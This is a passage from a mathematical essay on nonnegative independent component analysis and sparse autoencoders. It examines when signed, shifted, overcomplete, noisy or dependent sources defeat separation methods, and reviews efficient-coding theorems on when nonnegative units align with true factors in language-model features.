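Pehlevan and colleagues remark that their derivation needs only uncorrelated sources, not independent ones. Uncorrelated sources do solve the similarity problem, but there may be other solutions. They say that uniqueness is hard to establish, and cite a necessary condition for it, which is that each source be exactly zero in at least one observation.

That condition is not sufficient. Suppose the pair $(s_1, s_2)$ equals $(0, 0)$ with probability 1/4, $(3, 1)$ with probability 3/8 and $(1, 3)$ with probability 3/8. Each source has mean 1.5, and the average of $s_1 s_2$ is $6 \times 3/8 = 2.25$, which is $1.5^2$. The sources are thus uncorrelated, and both are zero a quarter of the time. Yet we can rotate the three points by up to 18 degrees in either direction without making any coordinate negative, because neither source is ever active without the other,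 so no point except the origin lies on an axis.

If the data touch the axes, we don't need to assume independence. *Blind Separation of Non Negative Sources by Convex Analysis* presents a method called CAMNS that instead assumes local dominance, meaning that for every source there is at least one observation in which that source is positive and all the other sources are zero. We don't have to know which observation it is.

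The method treats each source as one long vector $\mathbf{s}_i$ that lists its values in all observations, and each recording as a weighted sum of these vectors. We can arrange for the weights in each recording to sum to one, by dividing every recording and every source by its total over all observations (provided that no total is zero). Now consider all combinations

$$\beta_1 \mathbf{s}_1 + \dots + \beta_n \mathbf{s}_n, \qquad \beta_1 + \dots + \beta_n = 1.$$

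The recordings are among these combinations of the sources, and if $A$ has linearly independent columns, we can work out the whole set from the recordings alone. We then keep only the combinations with no negative entry. In the observation where only source $i$ is active, a combination's entry equals $\beta_i$ times a positive number, so none of the $\beta_i$ can be negative. The remaining combinations are the weighted averages of the sources. They form a triangle for three sources and a higher-dimensional simplex for more, with the true sources at the corners. Maximising a linear function over such a set leads to a corner, so a series of linear programs can find all the sources. The procedure doesn't use whitening, and the sources may be correlated.

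Local dominance is plausible for sparse or high-contrast signals, such as images in which each object has some region to itself. It also allows sources to be dependent, as French text and accents are, since some French words have no accents and some Spanish words do. The condition is harder to meet when there are many sources, because each needs an observation in which it alone is active, and sparse autoencoders commonly describe a single token with 80 or more latents. Weaker conditions, such as tight scattering, specify how widely the sources' joint values must spread. CAMNS is also likely to be sensitive to noise, because the position of a corner can depend on a handful of observations.

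## What breaks when features are signed, shifted or too numerous

Plumbley's theorem requires sources that stay on one side of a known zero, and at least as many dimensions as sources. Language model features might violate these conditions. A sentiment feature, for example, might run from negative to positive, and its neutral point might not be at the origin of the activation space. The calculations below use the mixing model $x = As$ to show how each violation would affect the method and what one could do about it. Only experiments can show whether the features of a real model violate the conditions in these ways.

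### Signed sources flatten the objective

Take $n$ independent sources with mean zero and variance 1, each symmetric about zero. A Laplace source, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, is a typical example. Each source has the same distribution as its negative, and the sources are independent, so the whole vector $s$ has the same distribution as $-s$. The same is then true of any output $y = \sum_i q_i s_i$ with weights of unit length. Its positive and negative halves contribute equally to its variance:

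$$\mathbb{E}[\min(0,y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\max(0,y)^2] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[y^2] = \tfrac12.$$

The objective $J$ sums the left-hand side over all outputs, so it equals $n/2$ at every rotation, leaving nothing to minimise. With a million observations, sampling error would typically move the measured value for one output about 0.001 away from 1/2, and these errors would lead the algorithm to an arbitrary rotation. The algorithm would still return an answer, so a user should check whether $J$ at the minimum is near $n/2$, which suggests that the outputs are symmetric.

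The flatness comes from symmetry, and a signed source need not be symmetric. Suppose we subtract the means from two exponential sources with variance 1, so that each ranges from −1 to infinity. $J$ is then 0.53 at the correct rotation, which is a local minimum, and 0.82 at 45 degrees in either direction. The objective therefore still gives some information about the correct rotation when the sources are skewed. However, the theorem no longer applies, and a minimum of 0.53 doesn't guarantee that the rotation is correct, as a minimum of zero would.

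The repair is to go back to ordinary ICA, which needs sources that are not Gaussian but doesn't care about their signs. One common criterion is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised variable minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. For independent sources with mean zero and variance 1, and weights $w$ of unit length, Forré derives

$$\operatorname{kurt}\Big(\sum_i w_i s_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i^4 \operatorname{kurt}(s_i).$$

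The absolute value of this sum is largest when $w$ selects a single source whose kurtosis is largest in absolute value. A Laplace source has excess kurtosis 3, so we can compare the two criteria directly for two Laplace sources.

| Rotation error | $J$ | Excess kurtosis of each output |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 3.00 |
| 10° | 1 | 2.82 |
| 30° | 1 | 1.88 |
| 45° | 1 | 1.50 |

Kurtosis also misses some non-Gaussian sources. Forré's example is a source that equals $a$ or $-a$ with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise zero. Its excess kurtosis is exactly zero although it is far from Gaussian, so finding it requires a different measure. Sources that are nonzero less often are much easier to find. If the probabilities are 1/100 each, the excess kurtosis is 47. Sparse signed features would therefore be good targets for ordinary ICA.

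### An unknown offset

Some signed sources become nonnegative if we move their zero. If $s_i$ never falls below $-c_i$, then $s_i' = s_i + c_i$ is nonnegative, and it is well-grounded as long as $s_i$ comes arbitrarily close to its lower limit. Substituting this into the model gives

$$x = As = As' - Ac.$$

The recordings are now a mixture of suitable nonnegative sources plus a constant vector that we don't know. The constant doesn't affect the covariance, so we can still compute the whitening matrix $V$. But the whitened cloud no longer has its corner at the origin. Depending on the direction of the offset, there may be no rotation that puts the cloud in the positive quadrant, or there may be a range of them.

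We could estimate the offset by shifting each output until its smallest value is zero. Every rotation then passes the test for negative values, so we need another way to choose between them. If the sources are bounded on both sides, we can choose the rotation that gives the outputs the smallest total range. An output with weights $q_i$ has a range of $\sum_i |q_i| R_i$, where $R_i$ is the range of source $i$, and the total over all outputs is smallest when each output contains a single source. For the on-off sources of the two-microphone example, each output has a range of 2 at the correct rotation, 2.32 at 10 degrees and 2.83 at 45 degrees. If the sources have no upper limit, as with exponential ones, an output with any negative weight has no lower limit, and only the correct rotation gives outputs that are all bounded below.

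Both rules depend on the most extreme observations, so a few outliers could make them fail. A safer approach is to run ordinary ICA on the centred data and then look at the histogram of each recovered source. A sparse source stays at one resting value in most observations, which produces a spike. The source is one-sided if the spike is at one edge of the histogram, and signed if there are values on both sides of the spike.

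A source without a resting value is harder to classify. Lipshutz and colleagues motivate nonnegative sources with the sense of smell, where zero is a physical limit because an odorant's concentration can't be negative. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give an example with no such natural zero. They trained a small network to tell in which direction one US city lies from another, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Linear probes (simple linear predictors) could read the coordinates of held-out cities from the network's embeddings with an $R^2$ of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the embedding directions for the two coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions instead, it fell to 22%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants.

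Prieto and colleagues call such quantities value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which indicate whether some property applies. Whether latitude is signed depends on where we measure it from. It is positive for every US city when measured from the equator, but negative for many of them when measured from their average latitude. Since latitude is bounded, we can always make it nonnegative by a shift, but we can't learn from this how the network uses it.

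Sparse autoencoders handle the offset with a learned baseline, which *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) describes as centring the data. Strictly speaking, the mean would be the wrong baseline for one-sided features. If a feature has strength 1 on 5% of tokens and 0 on the rest, subtracting its mean changes these values to 0.95 and −0.05. A ReLU latent can't represent the −0.05, so for the best fit the baseline should be the value the data takes when the features are absent.

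No shift helps if a source has no lower bound. Subtracting the smallest value makes any finite sample nonnegative, but for a Laplace source with density $\tfrac12 e^{-|s|}$ that value is around −6 after a thousand observations and −13 after a million. Only a handful of the shifted observations would be near zero, and the method needs such observations to determine the rotation.

### Splitting one signed source into two

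A different way to get nonnegative sources is to write a signed one as the difference of its positive and negative parts:

$$s = s^+ - s^-, \qquad s^+ = \max(s, 0), \qquad s^- = \max(-s, 0).$$

A signed source $s$ with column $a$ in the mixing matrix can be split into two nonnegative sources, $s^+ = \max(s, 0)$ and $s^- = \max(-s, 0)$, with columns $a$ and $-a$, because $as = as^+ + (-a)s^-$. This works for any signed source, including unbounded ones, and leaves the data unchanged, but it violates two other assumptions of nonnegative ICA.

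Splitting each of the $n$ signed sources into a positive and a negative part makes the mixing non-invertible. There are now $2n$ sources, and the new mixing matrix $[A, -A]$ has twice as many columns as $A$ but the same rank. If we add the same amount $t$ to both parts of a source whose column in $A$ is $a$, the contributions $ta$ and $-ta$ cancel, so the data determine only the difference between the two parts. To get a unique answer we need an extra rule, for example that at most one part of each pair may be nonzero. The sparsity penalty of an autoencoder has this effect, since adding a shared amount to both parts increases the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

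Second, the two parts depend on each other. Whenever one is positive, the other is zero, so their product is always zero and their covariance is $-\mathbb{E}[s^+]\,\mathbb{E}[s^-]$. For a Laplace source with density $\tfrac12 e^{-|s|}$, each part has mean 1/2 and mean square 1, hence variance 3/4. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac34} = -\frac13.$$

The correlation is much weaker for sparse sources. If the source is nonzero with probability $\rho$, and Laplace-distributed when nonzero, the same calculation gives a correlation of $-\rho/(4-\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.01$ this is about −0.0025, which would be easy to overlook.

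ICA can't undo the split either. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, cite a theorem of Eriksson and Koivunen's on mixtures without Gaussian sources. The data determine the columns of the mixing matrix, up to order and scale, if and only if no two columns lie on the same line. The columns $a$ and $-a$ lie on the same line. Forré shows that we can always merge two sources on one line into a single source, and that independent sources remain independent after the merge. ICA can therefore never find more than one source per line, and that source can take both signs.

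*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) treats pairs of opposite directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as a defect. Each pair uses two latents to cover one line, and most guarantees in dictionary learning assume that no two directions are so closely aligned. The paper recommends a signed code, which needs only one latent per line. This is the right fix if the feature is signed, but if the line contains two unrelated one-sided features, a signed code merges them.

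### More sources than dimensions

Suppose that the sources are independent, nonnegative and well-grounded, but that there are $n$ of them in $d < n$ dimensions. We can still whiten the data, as Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*. After whitening, $VA$ still satisfies $(VA)(VA)^\top = I$, so its rows are orthogonal, but it has $d$ rows and $n$ columns. The next step has no square rotation to undo, because a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions and the $n$ columns therefore can't all be orthogonal.

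We can also see this from Plumbley's proof. As before, if all outputs are nonnegative, each source appears in only one of them. But there are more sources than outputs, so some sources must share an output, which is only possible if their columns in $A$ point in exactly the same direction. If no two columns do, every rotation leaves some output sometimes negative, so $J$ never reaches zero.

In the simplest example, three sources lie in a plane, with columns 120 degrees apart. The positive quadrant covers only 90 degrees, so any rotation leaves at least two columns outside it, and their sources produce negative outputs when active alone.

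*Overcomplete ICA.* The data can still determine the mixing matrix when the rotation step fails. Eriksson and Koivunen proved that the data determine this matrix for any number of non-Gaussian sources, provided no two of its columns are parallel. Wang and Seigal extend this to mixtures with one Gaussian source. In that case, the data determine almost every mixing matrix in $d$ dimensions if there are at most $d(d-1)/2$ sources, which is 294,528 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

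The algorithm of Podosinnikova and colleagues starts from the covariance of the data, which is a weighted sum of the matrices $a_i a_i^\top$, one for each source, where the weights are the variances of the sources. If we weight each observation $x$ by $e^{t^\top x}$ for some vector $t$ and compute the covariance again, the variances change but the matrices $a_i a_i^\top$ stay the same. Repeating this for many vectors $t$ gives many different weighted sums of the same matrices, and convex optimisation can then extract the matrices. They conjecture that this works for up to $d^2/4$ sources in $d$ dimensions, and prove that it can recover a column $a_i$ for up to nearly $2d\log d$ sources when the columns point in random directions. In 768 dimensions, these limits are about 147,000 and 10,000 sources.

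Using this algorithm for language models has two obstacles. First, separating 100,000 sources in 768 dimensions would take at least 100,000 covariance matrices, which together have about 30 billion distinct entries. Second, the matrix $aa^\top$ is the same for $a$ and $-a$, so the algorithm finds the line that $a$ lies on but not which way $a$ points along it.

Wang and Seigal note that we can't recover the sources by inverting $A$, even if we know it perfectly. In the example with three columns at 120 degrees, the columns add up to zero, so increasing all three sources by the same amount doesn't change the activation vector. If the true values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector, and anyone who prefers sparse explanations would choose them instead.

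A sparse autoencoder may do worse. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified autoencoder without biases or a sparsity penalty, and shows that for arrangements like this one, an optimal encoder multiplies the activation by $A^\top$ and applies a ReLU. For the same three values, this encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features are lost. This does not happen when only one feature is active at a time.

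### Antipodal pairs

Superposition also leads to a more subtle problem, which bears directly on whether features are one-sided. It arises from the antipodal pairs that Elhage and colleagues found in their small networks in 2022. In the smallest case, the network has to compress two features into one number and then reconstruct both through a ReLU. It can store only one of them, or it can store the difference

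$$x = s_1 - s_2$$

and reconstruct the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. If only $s_1$ is active, $x$ is positive, the first reconstruction is exact, and the second is correctly zero. Errors arise only when both are active.

In the paper's data, each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with probability $p$, and zero otherwise. Suppose the network stores the difference between two features. When both are active, each reconstruction is off by the smaller of the two values, and the expected total squared error is $p^2/3$. If the network instead stores only the first feature and always outputs the mean of the second, the error is the second feature's variance, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Storing the difference gives a smaller error whenever $p < 4/7$, and when $p = 0.05$ the error is about one-nineteenth as large.

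Larger networks showed the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at 1/2, the value for antipodal pairs, over a wide range of sparsity levels. When only one feature is active at a time, negative interference causes no error because the ReLU removes it. Features that never occurred together were especially likely to end up opposite each other. Prieto and colleagues later saw antipodal pairs in a network with 12 correlated features when it had 6 to 10 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features formed a circle.

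These experiments show that antipodal pairs are an efficient way to store one-sided features, but we can't infer from them whether the features of language models are one-sided, because Elhage and colleagues generated the data with only nonnegative feature values. Researchers still commonly use the same kind of data, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

**One signed feature or two nonnegative ones.** Suppose a language model's activations along some direction are $x = s_1 - s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are nonnegative sources, but we observe only $x$. A single signed source $s = s_1 - s_2$ always fits, so we could detect that there are two sources only if some other property of the data distinguished the two cases.

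The only telling observations are those in which both sources are active. If each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, these make up a share of

$$\frac{p^2}{1-(1-p)^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

of all the observations with any activity.

| Probability that each source is active | Share of active observations with both active |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

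For rare features, nearly all the data look as if a single source were positive on some tokens and negative on others. If feature strengths are uniform, as in Elhage and colleagues, the tokens on which both features are active add a slight excess of small values. Detecting this excess reliably at $p = 1\%$ would take about a million active observations, or more than 50 million tokens, even if one knew the exact distribution of the strengths.

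With exponentially distributed strengths, there is no excess to detect. The difference of two independent exponential variables is exactly a Laplace variable. One can verify this with characteristic functions (Fourier transforms of probability distributions), which multiply when we add independent variables:

$$\frac{1}{1-it}\cdot\frac{1}{1+it} = \frac{1}{1+t^2}.$$

The factors on the left are the characteristic functions of an exponential variable and the negative of another, and Forré lists the right-hand side as the characteristic function of the Laplace distribution. If only one source is active, $x$ is also Laplace, because both signs are equally likely. So $x$ is zero with probability $(1-p)^2$ and otherwise Laplace, whatever the value of $p$. A single signed source could have this same distribution, so no statistical test on $x$ could distinguish the two hypotheses.

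The output of a decomposition therefore depends on the method as much as on the features. Whether a network has one signed feature or two one-sided features in opposite directions, ICA returns one signed component, because it merges everything on one line. An autoencoder with a nonnegative code needs two latents in both cases. Neither result shows which kind of feature the network has.

To tell whether the two sides of a line are one signed feature or two separate features, we need information from outside the activations. If we can guess what the two sides represent, we can look for texts that have both properties. Such texts exist if the features are unrelated, and the activation should partly cancel, but none exist for a truly signed feature, such as a number above or below average. Cui and colleagues give an example of this cancellation, in which the autoencoder recovers features with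 strengths 1.0 and 0.8 on opposite sides of a line as 0.2 and 0. A text that strongly has both properties would therefore look like one that weakly has the first. Researchers can also examine whether the two sides have opposite meanings and opposite effects on the model's output.

Chen and colleagues assume nonnegative coefficients in their theory of sparse autoencoders because, they argue, the opposite of a feature's direction would often correspond to a totally different or even contradictory concept. A totally different concept suggests that two one-sided features share a line, but we would expect a contradictory concept, such as cold opposite hot, if temperature were a single signed feature.

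### Noise and dependent features

With noise, the expected squared negative part of the outputs stays above zero even at the correct rotation, so a minimum above zero no longer shows that the assumptions about the sources are wrong. Suppose that each output contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Whenever its source is zero, the output is negative half the time, and its expected squared negative part is $\sigma^2/2$. For two on-off sources that are each zero half the time, with $\sigma = 0.1$, the total at the correct rotation is 0.005, as much as an error of 4 degrees would produce without noise.

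In principle, one can still separate the sources. Forré proves that the data determine the mixing matrix and the distributions of the sources, despite Gaussian noise of any covariance, if the matrix has linearly independent columns and the sources are independent and Gaussian-free. A source is Gaussian-free if it is not the sum of an independent Gaussian variable and something else. Every nonnegative source meets this condition, because adding an independent Gaussian variable to anything makes the sum unbounded below. Some signed sources also meet it, such as those with a Laplace distribution. However, the value of a source in a single observation remains uncertain.

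Dependence between features distorts the whitening step, and the effect depends on the sign of the correlation. Take two nonnegative sources with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, each of which is sometimes active alone. Whitening forces the outputs to be uncorrelated, which the sources are not, so the outputs can't be the sources. One possible result is

$$y_1 = 1.12\,s_1 - 0.30\,s_2, \qquad y_2 = 1.12\,s_2 - 0.30\,s_1,$$

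and each output is negative when the other source is active alone. No rotation avoids this, because two outputs with only nonnegative weights on positively correlated sources would be positively correlated themselves.

Negative correlation causes a failure that is harder to notice. With a correlation of −1/3, a possible result is $y_1 = 1.05\,s_1 + 0.18\,s_2$, with the sources swapped for $y_2$. Both outputs are nonnegative, so $J$ is zero and the method appears to have succeeded, although each output contains about a sixth as much of the wrong source as of the right one. Where local dominance holds, CAMNS avoids both problems because it doesn't whiten the data.

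Dependence between one-sided features can make them look signed. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Each feature is 0 or 1, so all of them are one-sided. Months that are close in the calendar tend to appear in the same passages, and the network placed the directions for the twelve months roughly in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. With this arrangement, the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". An axis through such a circle can have winter months on one side and summer months on the other, so a method that looks for a few strong directions could easily report it as a signed feature for the season.

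## When nonnegative units line up with the true factors

Plumbley's theorem assumes nonnegative sources and leaves it to an algorithm to find the right rotation. Two papers from 2026 prove that, under certain conditions, a network with nonnegative units will separate the sources by itself and give each one its own unit. The first paper's theory also allows signed sources, while the second's requires the sources to be nonnegative too.

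### The cost of staying above zero

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, study an autoencoder for data of the familiar form $x = As$, where the columns of $A$ are linearly independent. Both of its layers are affine (linear plus a constant), it must reconstruct the data perfectly, and its hidden units $h$ can't be negative:

$$h = W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}, \qquad x = W_{\text{out}}h + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad h \ge 0.$$

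Of all the autoencoders that meet these requirements, they look for the one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2 + \lambda\big(\|W_{\text{in}}\|_F^2 + \|W_{\text{out}}\|_F^2\big).$$

The first term is the energy of the activity, and the second is weight decay, which favours small weights. There must be more units than sources.

Without the constraint $h \ge 0$, we could rotate the hidden layer freely without changing either term, so nothing would make the units match the sources. With the constraint, each unit needs a bias large enough to lift its lowest value to zero. This bias raises the energy by an amount that depends on the rotation.

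Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, had already solved the case where the columns of $A$ are orthogonal. They explain the effect with two uncorrelated sources of mean zero. The network can store $s_1 + s_2$ in one mixed unit, or each source in its own unit. The total variance is the same either way, so the difference in energy depends only on the biases. The mixed unit needs the bias $b = -\min(s_1 + s_2)$, and the separate units need $b_1 = -\min s_1$ and $b_2 = -\min s_2$. Mixing saves energy if $b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$.

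In the two-microphone example, the centred on-off sources equal −1 or 1. Both are sometimes −1, so the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4. The separate units each need a bias of 1, and their squares sum to only 2. Separate units have the smaller sum of squared biases whenever two sources sometimes reach their lowest values together, because then $b = b_1 + b_2$, and the square of a sum of positive numbers is larger than the sum of their squares.

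A network can also mix sources by storing their difference. We saw earlier that a pair of sources with the values (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3) can be uncorrelated and still allow rotations of up to 18 degrees. Each source has mean 1.5, so two separate units need squared biases of $2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5$. The first source is never at its minimum while the second is at its maximum, so a unit that stores $s_1 - s_2$ needs a bias of only 2. Its square is 4, which is less than 4.5, so the network mixes these sources.

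### Range instead of independence

These examples depend only on which extreme values occur together. For orthogonal columns, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues prove that the optimal network separates the sources if every pair of them reaches all combinations of its extreme values, no matter how often each combination occurs. Two on-off sources that agree in 95% of observations have a correlation of 0.9, but the optimal network still represents each in its own unit because the other 5% include both cases where only one source is on. Nonnegative ICA would fail on these sources because they are correlated.

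In numerical tests, removing a single critical observation from one dataset changed the optimal solution from separate to mixed units. Across many generated datasets, the condition correctly predicted when the units would be separate, but a measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not.

They also trained nonlinear networks, which the theory doesn't cover. In one task, the input was an image with a single lit pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. The hidden layer used a ReLU, with penalties on activity and weights. When region and position were independent, separate hidden units encoded them, but only with the ReLU and the penalties. Removing the corner combinations from the data, where the region and position numbers are both extreme, made the units increasingly mix the two factors,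 while removing the diagonal didn't, even though it changed the data more drastically.

### Tight scattering

If the columns of $A$ aren't orthogonal, the weight penalty also affects whether the network mixes the sources. To state the condition of Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, let $\bar s$ be the sources after subtracting their means, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, $m_j$ the lowest value of $\bar s_j$, and $G = A^\top A$. If a source's lowest value is further from its mean than its highest, we flip its sign first. Now define

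$$F = \lambda DGD - \lambda G^{-1} - \Sigma, \qquad D_{jj}^2 = \frac{\Sigma_{jj} + m_j^2 + \lambda (G^{-1})_{jj}}{\lambda G_{jj}},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix. The equation $v^\top F^{-1} v = 1$ usually describes an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two sources. The sources are tightly scattered if the convex hull of the centred data (the smallest convex shape that contains all the points) encloses this ellipse, and the two boundaries touch only at the extremes along the axes. The theorem is that the optimal autoencoder dedicates each active unit to a single source, and gives every source at least one unit, if and only if the sources are tightly scattered.

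We can rewrite the condition as an inequality that must hold for every vector of weights $w$:

$$\big(\min_i\, w^\top \bar s^{[i]}\big)^2 \ge w^\top F w,$$

where $i$ runs over the observations and equality is allowed only if $w$ points along an axis. Suppose the network already has separate units and we add a further unit with small weights $w$. The left-hand side is the energy that its bias would cost, and the right-hand side is what the network would save elsewhere. Along the axes the two are equal, because $F_{jj} = m_j^2$, so a second unit for the same source makes no difference.

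The condition is necessary because, if the inequality fails for some $w$, adding a mixed unit lowers the objective. Sufficiency is harder to show, since the inequality only rules out improvements from small changes, and a better solution might exist far away. To exclude this, the researchers rewrite the problem in terms of the inner products between the hidden vectors of all pairs of observations, the same similarity matrix that Pehlevan and colleagues used. This makes the problem convex, so a local optimum is also a global one. The part about touching boundaries then rules out mixed solutions that are equally good.

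**Effect of the mixing matrix.** For independent on-off sources and a mixing matrix with orthogonal columns, $F$ is the identity matrix. With $w = (1, 1)$, the inequality is $4 \ge 2$, and the autoencoder separates the sources. But in the two-microphone example, the columns $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ are 37 degrees apart, and the right-hand side is at least 5.2 for every $\lambda$. The inequality fails, so the autoencoder mixes the sources even though they meet every condition of Plumbley's theorem. When $\lambda$ is small, mixing lowers the objective by about 2%. With columns of equal length, the autoencoder would separate these sources only if the columns were more than 60 degrees apart.

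Correlation between the sources can reverse this result. If the on-off sources have correlation $\rho$, the right-hand side for small $\lambda$ is $5.2 - 2\rho$, so the autoencoder separates them if $\rho > 0.6$, meaning they agree in more than 80% of observations. Similar columns lower the loss from encoding the sources together, but positive correlation raises the loss from using a unit that stores their sum. Whitening would also solve the original problem, since it makes the columns of independent sources orthogonal.

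In simulations by Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, the network separated the sources in one dataset when the columns were orthogonal, but not when they pointed partly in opposite directions. In another dataset, it mixed the sources when the columns were orthogonal and separated them when the columns were aligned by a suitable amount. Alignment stretches the ellipse along one diagonal and narrows it along the other, so the ellipse may fit inside a cloud of points with no corners on the narrow side.

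The condition is very strict for continuous sources. The ellipse touches the line where a source is at its minimum, so the convex hull must include the point of contact. In a sample from a continuous distribution, only one observation lies on that line, and it will almost never be at that point. The units would then contain traces of other sources, though perhaps only small ones, since in the 2024 experiments the size of the violation was a good indicator of how mixed the units were. Sources that are often exactly at their minimum avoid this problem.

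Perfect reconstruction matters less, since the researchers derive a similar condition for an autoencoder that balances reconstruction error against the penalties, as sparse autoencoders do. In their example, the network separated the sources when the penalties were weak but mixed them when the penalties were stronger.

**Signed sources.** When the network separates the sources, a unit for source $j$ has the activity

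$$h = d_j\,(s_j - \min s_j)$$

for some scale $d_j > 0$, after any sign flip. The bias has moved the lowest value of the source to zero. If a source ranges from −3 to 5, its unit ranges from 0 to $8d_j$, and only the scale, the offset and the sign remain unknown. So even if every unit is nonnegative and follows exactly one source, the sources may still be signed.

**Unique units.** A second theorem in the same paper gives a condition under which the similarity problem of Pehlevan and colleagues has a unique solution, which they could not establish. Suppose nonnegative activities have mean vector $\mu$. If the convex hull of the data encloses an ellipse centred at $\mu$, for some positive definite $F$ with diagonal entries $\mu_j^2$, and touches it only at the extremes along the axes, then the only rotations or reflections that keep all activities nonnegative are permutations. Plumbley's theorem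 reaches the same conclusion but assumes independence.

### One variable, one unit or two

Because its encoder is affine, the autoencoder above can't split a signed source into a positive and a negative part. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington also consider an encoder that may be any nonlinear function of a single variable $I$, as long as its outputs are nonnegative and an affine decoder can recover $I$. They minimise the energy plus a penalty on the decoder's weights, and find that the optimal code uses at most two kinds of unit:

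$$\alpha_+ \max(I - b,\, 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha_- \max(b - I,\, 0).$$

These are called ON and OFF units, after cells in the retina that encode a variable in opposite directions. If $b$ is the lowest value of $I$, the OFF unit is always silent and a single channel encodes the whole variable. The paper's rule is that a single channel is optimal if

$$\Pr(I = 0) > \frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle},$$

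where the angle brackets denote averages.

The appendix derives the rule for $I - \min I$, with the probability of the minimum, $S$, on the left. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the mean and mean square of $I - \min I$. With the best choice of scale, a single channel has a penalty of $2\sqrt{\lambda M_2}$. If we raise $b$ a small $\epsilon$ above the minimum, the ON unit's penalty falls by $2\sqrt\lambda\,\epsilon M_1/\sqrt{M_2}$. The new OFF unit is active only at the minimum and adds a penalty of $2\sqrt\lambda\,\epsilon\sqrt S$, so the single channel is better if $S > M_1^2/M_2$. When the minimum is zero, this is the rule above.

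Suppose that $I$ is exponential with mean 1 with probability $p$, and otherwise zero. Then $\langle I\rangle = p$ and $\langle I^2\rangle = 2p$, and the condition is

$$1 - p > \frac{p^2}{2p} = \frac p2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac23.$$

If the active values are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues, the threshold is 4/7. Language model features are thought to be active far less often than that, so if they are one-sided, the rule predicts one unit for each feature.

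A signed variable that is usually zero is a different case, because zero is not its minimum. Suppose that $I$ is nonzero in 1% of observations and then has the Laplace density $\tfrac12 e^{-|I|}$. Its mean is zero and $\Pr(I = 0) = 0.99$, so the rule would favour a single channel if we ignored the restriction to minima. But in a million observations the lowest value would be around −8.5, so a single nonnegative unit would have to be strongly active whenever $I = 0$. The loss would be about 40 times that of an ON and an OFF unit that divide the range at zero. For symmetric variables, the appendix gives $b = 0$ as a solution for the two-channel code.

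An energy-saving network with nonnegative units would thus store a sparse one-sided feature in one unit and a sparse signed feature in two. We used the same sign splitting earlier to rewrite the sources, but here it follows from minimising energy.

### Classifiers that recover their sources

The second theory is about networks that learn to classify. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) assumes that $n$ sources $s$ produce an input $x = g(s)$ through an unknown invertible function $g$, which may be nonlinear. The true class probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(W^*s)$, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The network computes $m$ unit activities $h(s)$ from the input and predicts $\mathrm{softmax}(Uh(s))$. Let $n'$ be the rank of $W^*$ after subtracting its average row from every row. This rank is the number of independent directions in source space that affect the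 class probabilities.

Their first theorem covers networks with enough units, $m \ge n'$. Every network that reaches the lowest possible loss then has

$$h(s) = As + \nu(s), \qquad UA = W^*,$$

where the remainder $\nu(s)$ has no effect on the predictions because $U$ maps it to zero. The reason is that at the lowest loss the predicted probabilities are exactly right. The log-ratio of two predicted probabilities is linear in $h$, and the log-ratio of the true ones is linear in $s$. Together, these equations force the part of $h$ that affects the output to be linear in $s$.

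The network thus undoes the nonlinear function $g$, but this assumes that the log-ratios are linear in the true sources. If they were linear in the cubes of the sources, the network would recover the cubes instead.

The second theorem concerns single units and needs several more assumptions:

- There are exactly as many units as sources, and the class depends on all of them: $m = n = n'$.
- Within each class, the sources are independent and exponentially distributed. Their rates depend on the class, but the product of the rates is the same for all classes, and all classes are equally common.
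- The units are nonnegative.
- Among the networks with the lowest loss and a given total variance within classes, training selects the one with the least energy $\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2$.

Each unit is then a positive multiple of one source, and no two units share a source.

The proof resembles Plumbley's. With exactly $n$ units, the first theorem gives $h = As$ with no remainder. If only source $i$ is active, $h$ is a positive multiple of column $i$ of $A$, so $A$ has no negative entries because $h$ has none. Once the variance is fixed, the energy is a constant plus a positive multiple of $A_{ji}A_{jk}$ for every pair of different sources $i$ and $k$ and every unit $j$. The energy is lowest when all these products are zero, so no unit responds to two sources. Since $A$ is invertible, each unit responds to a different source.

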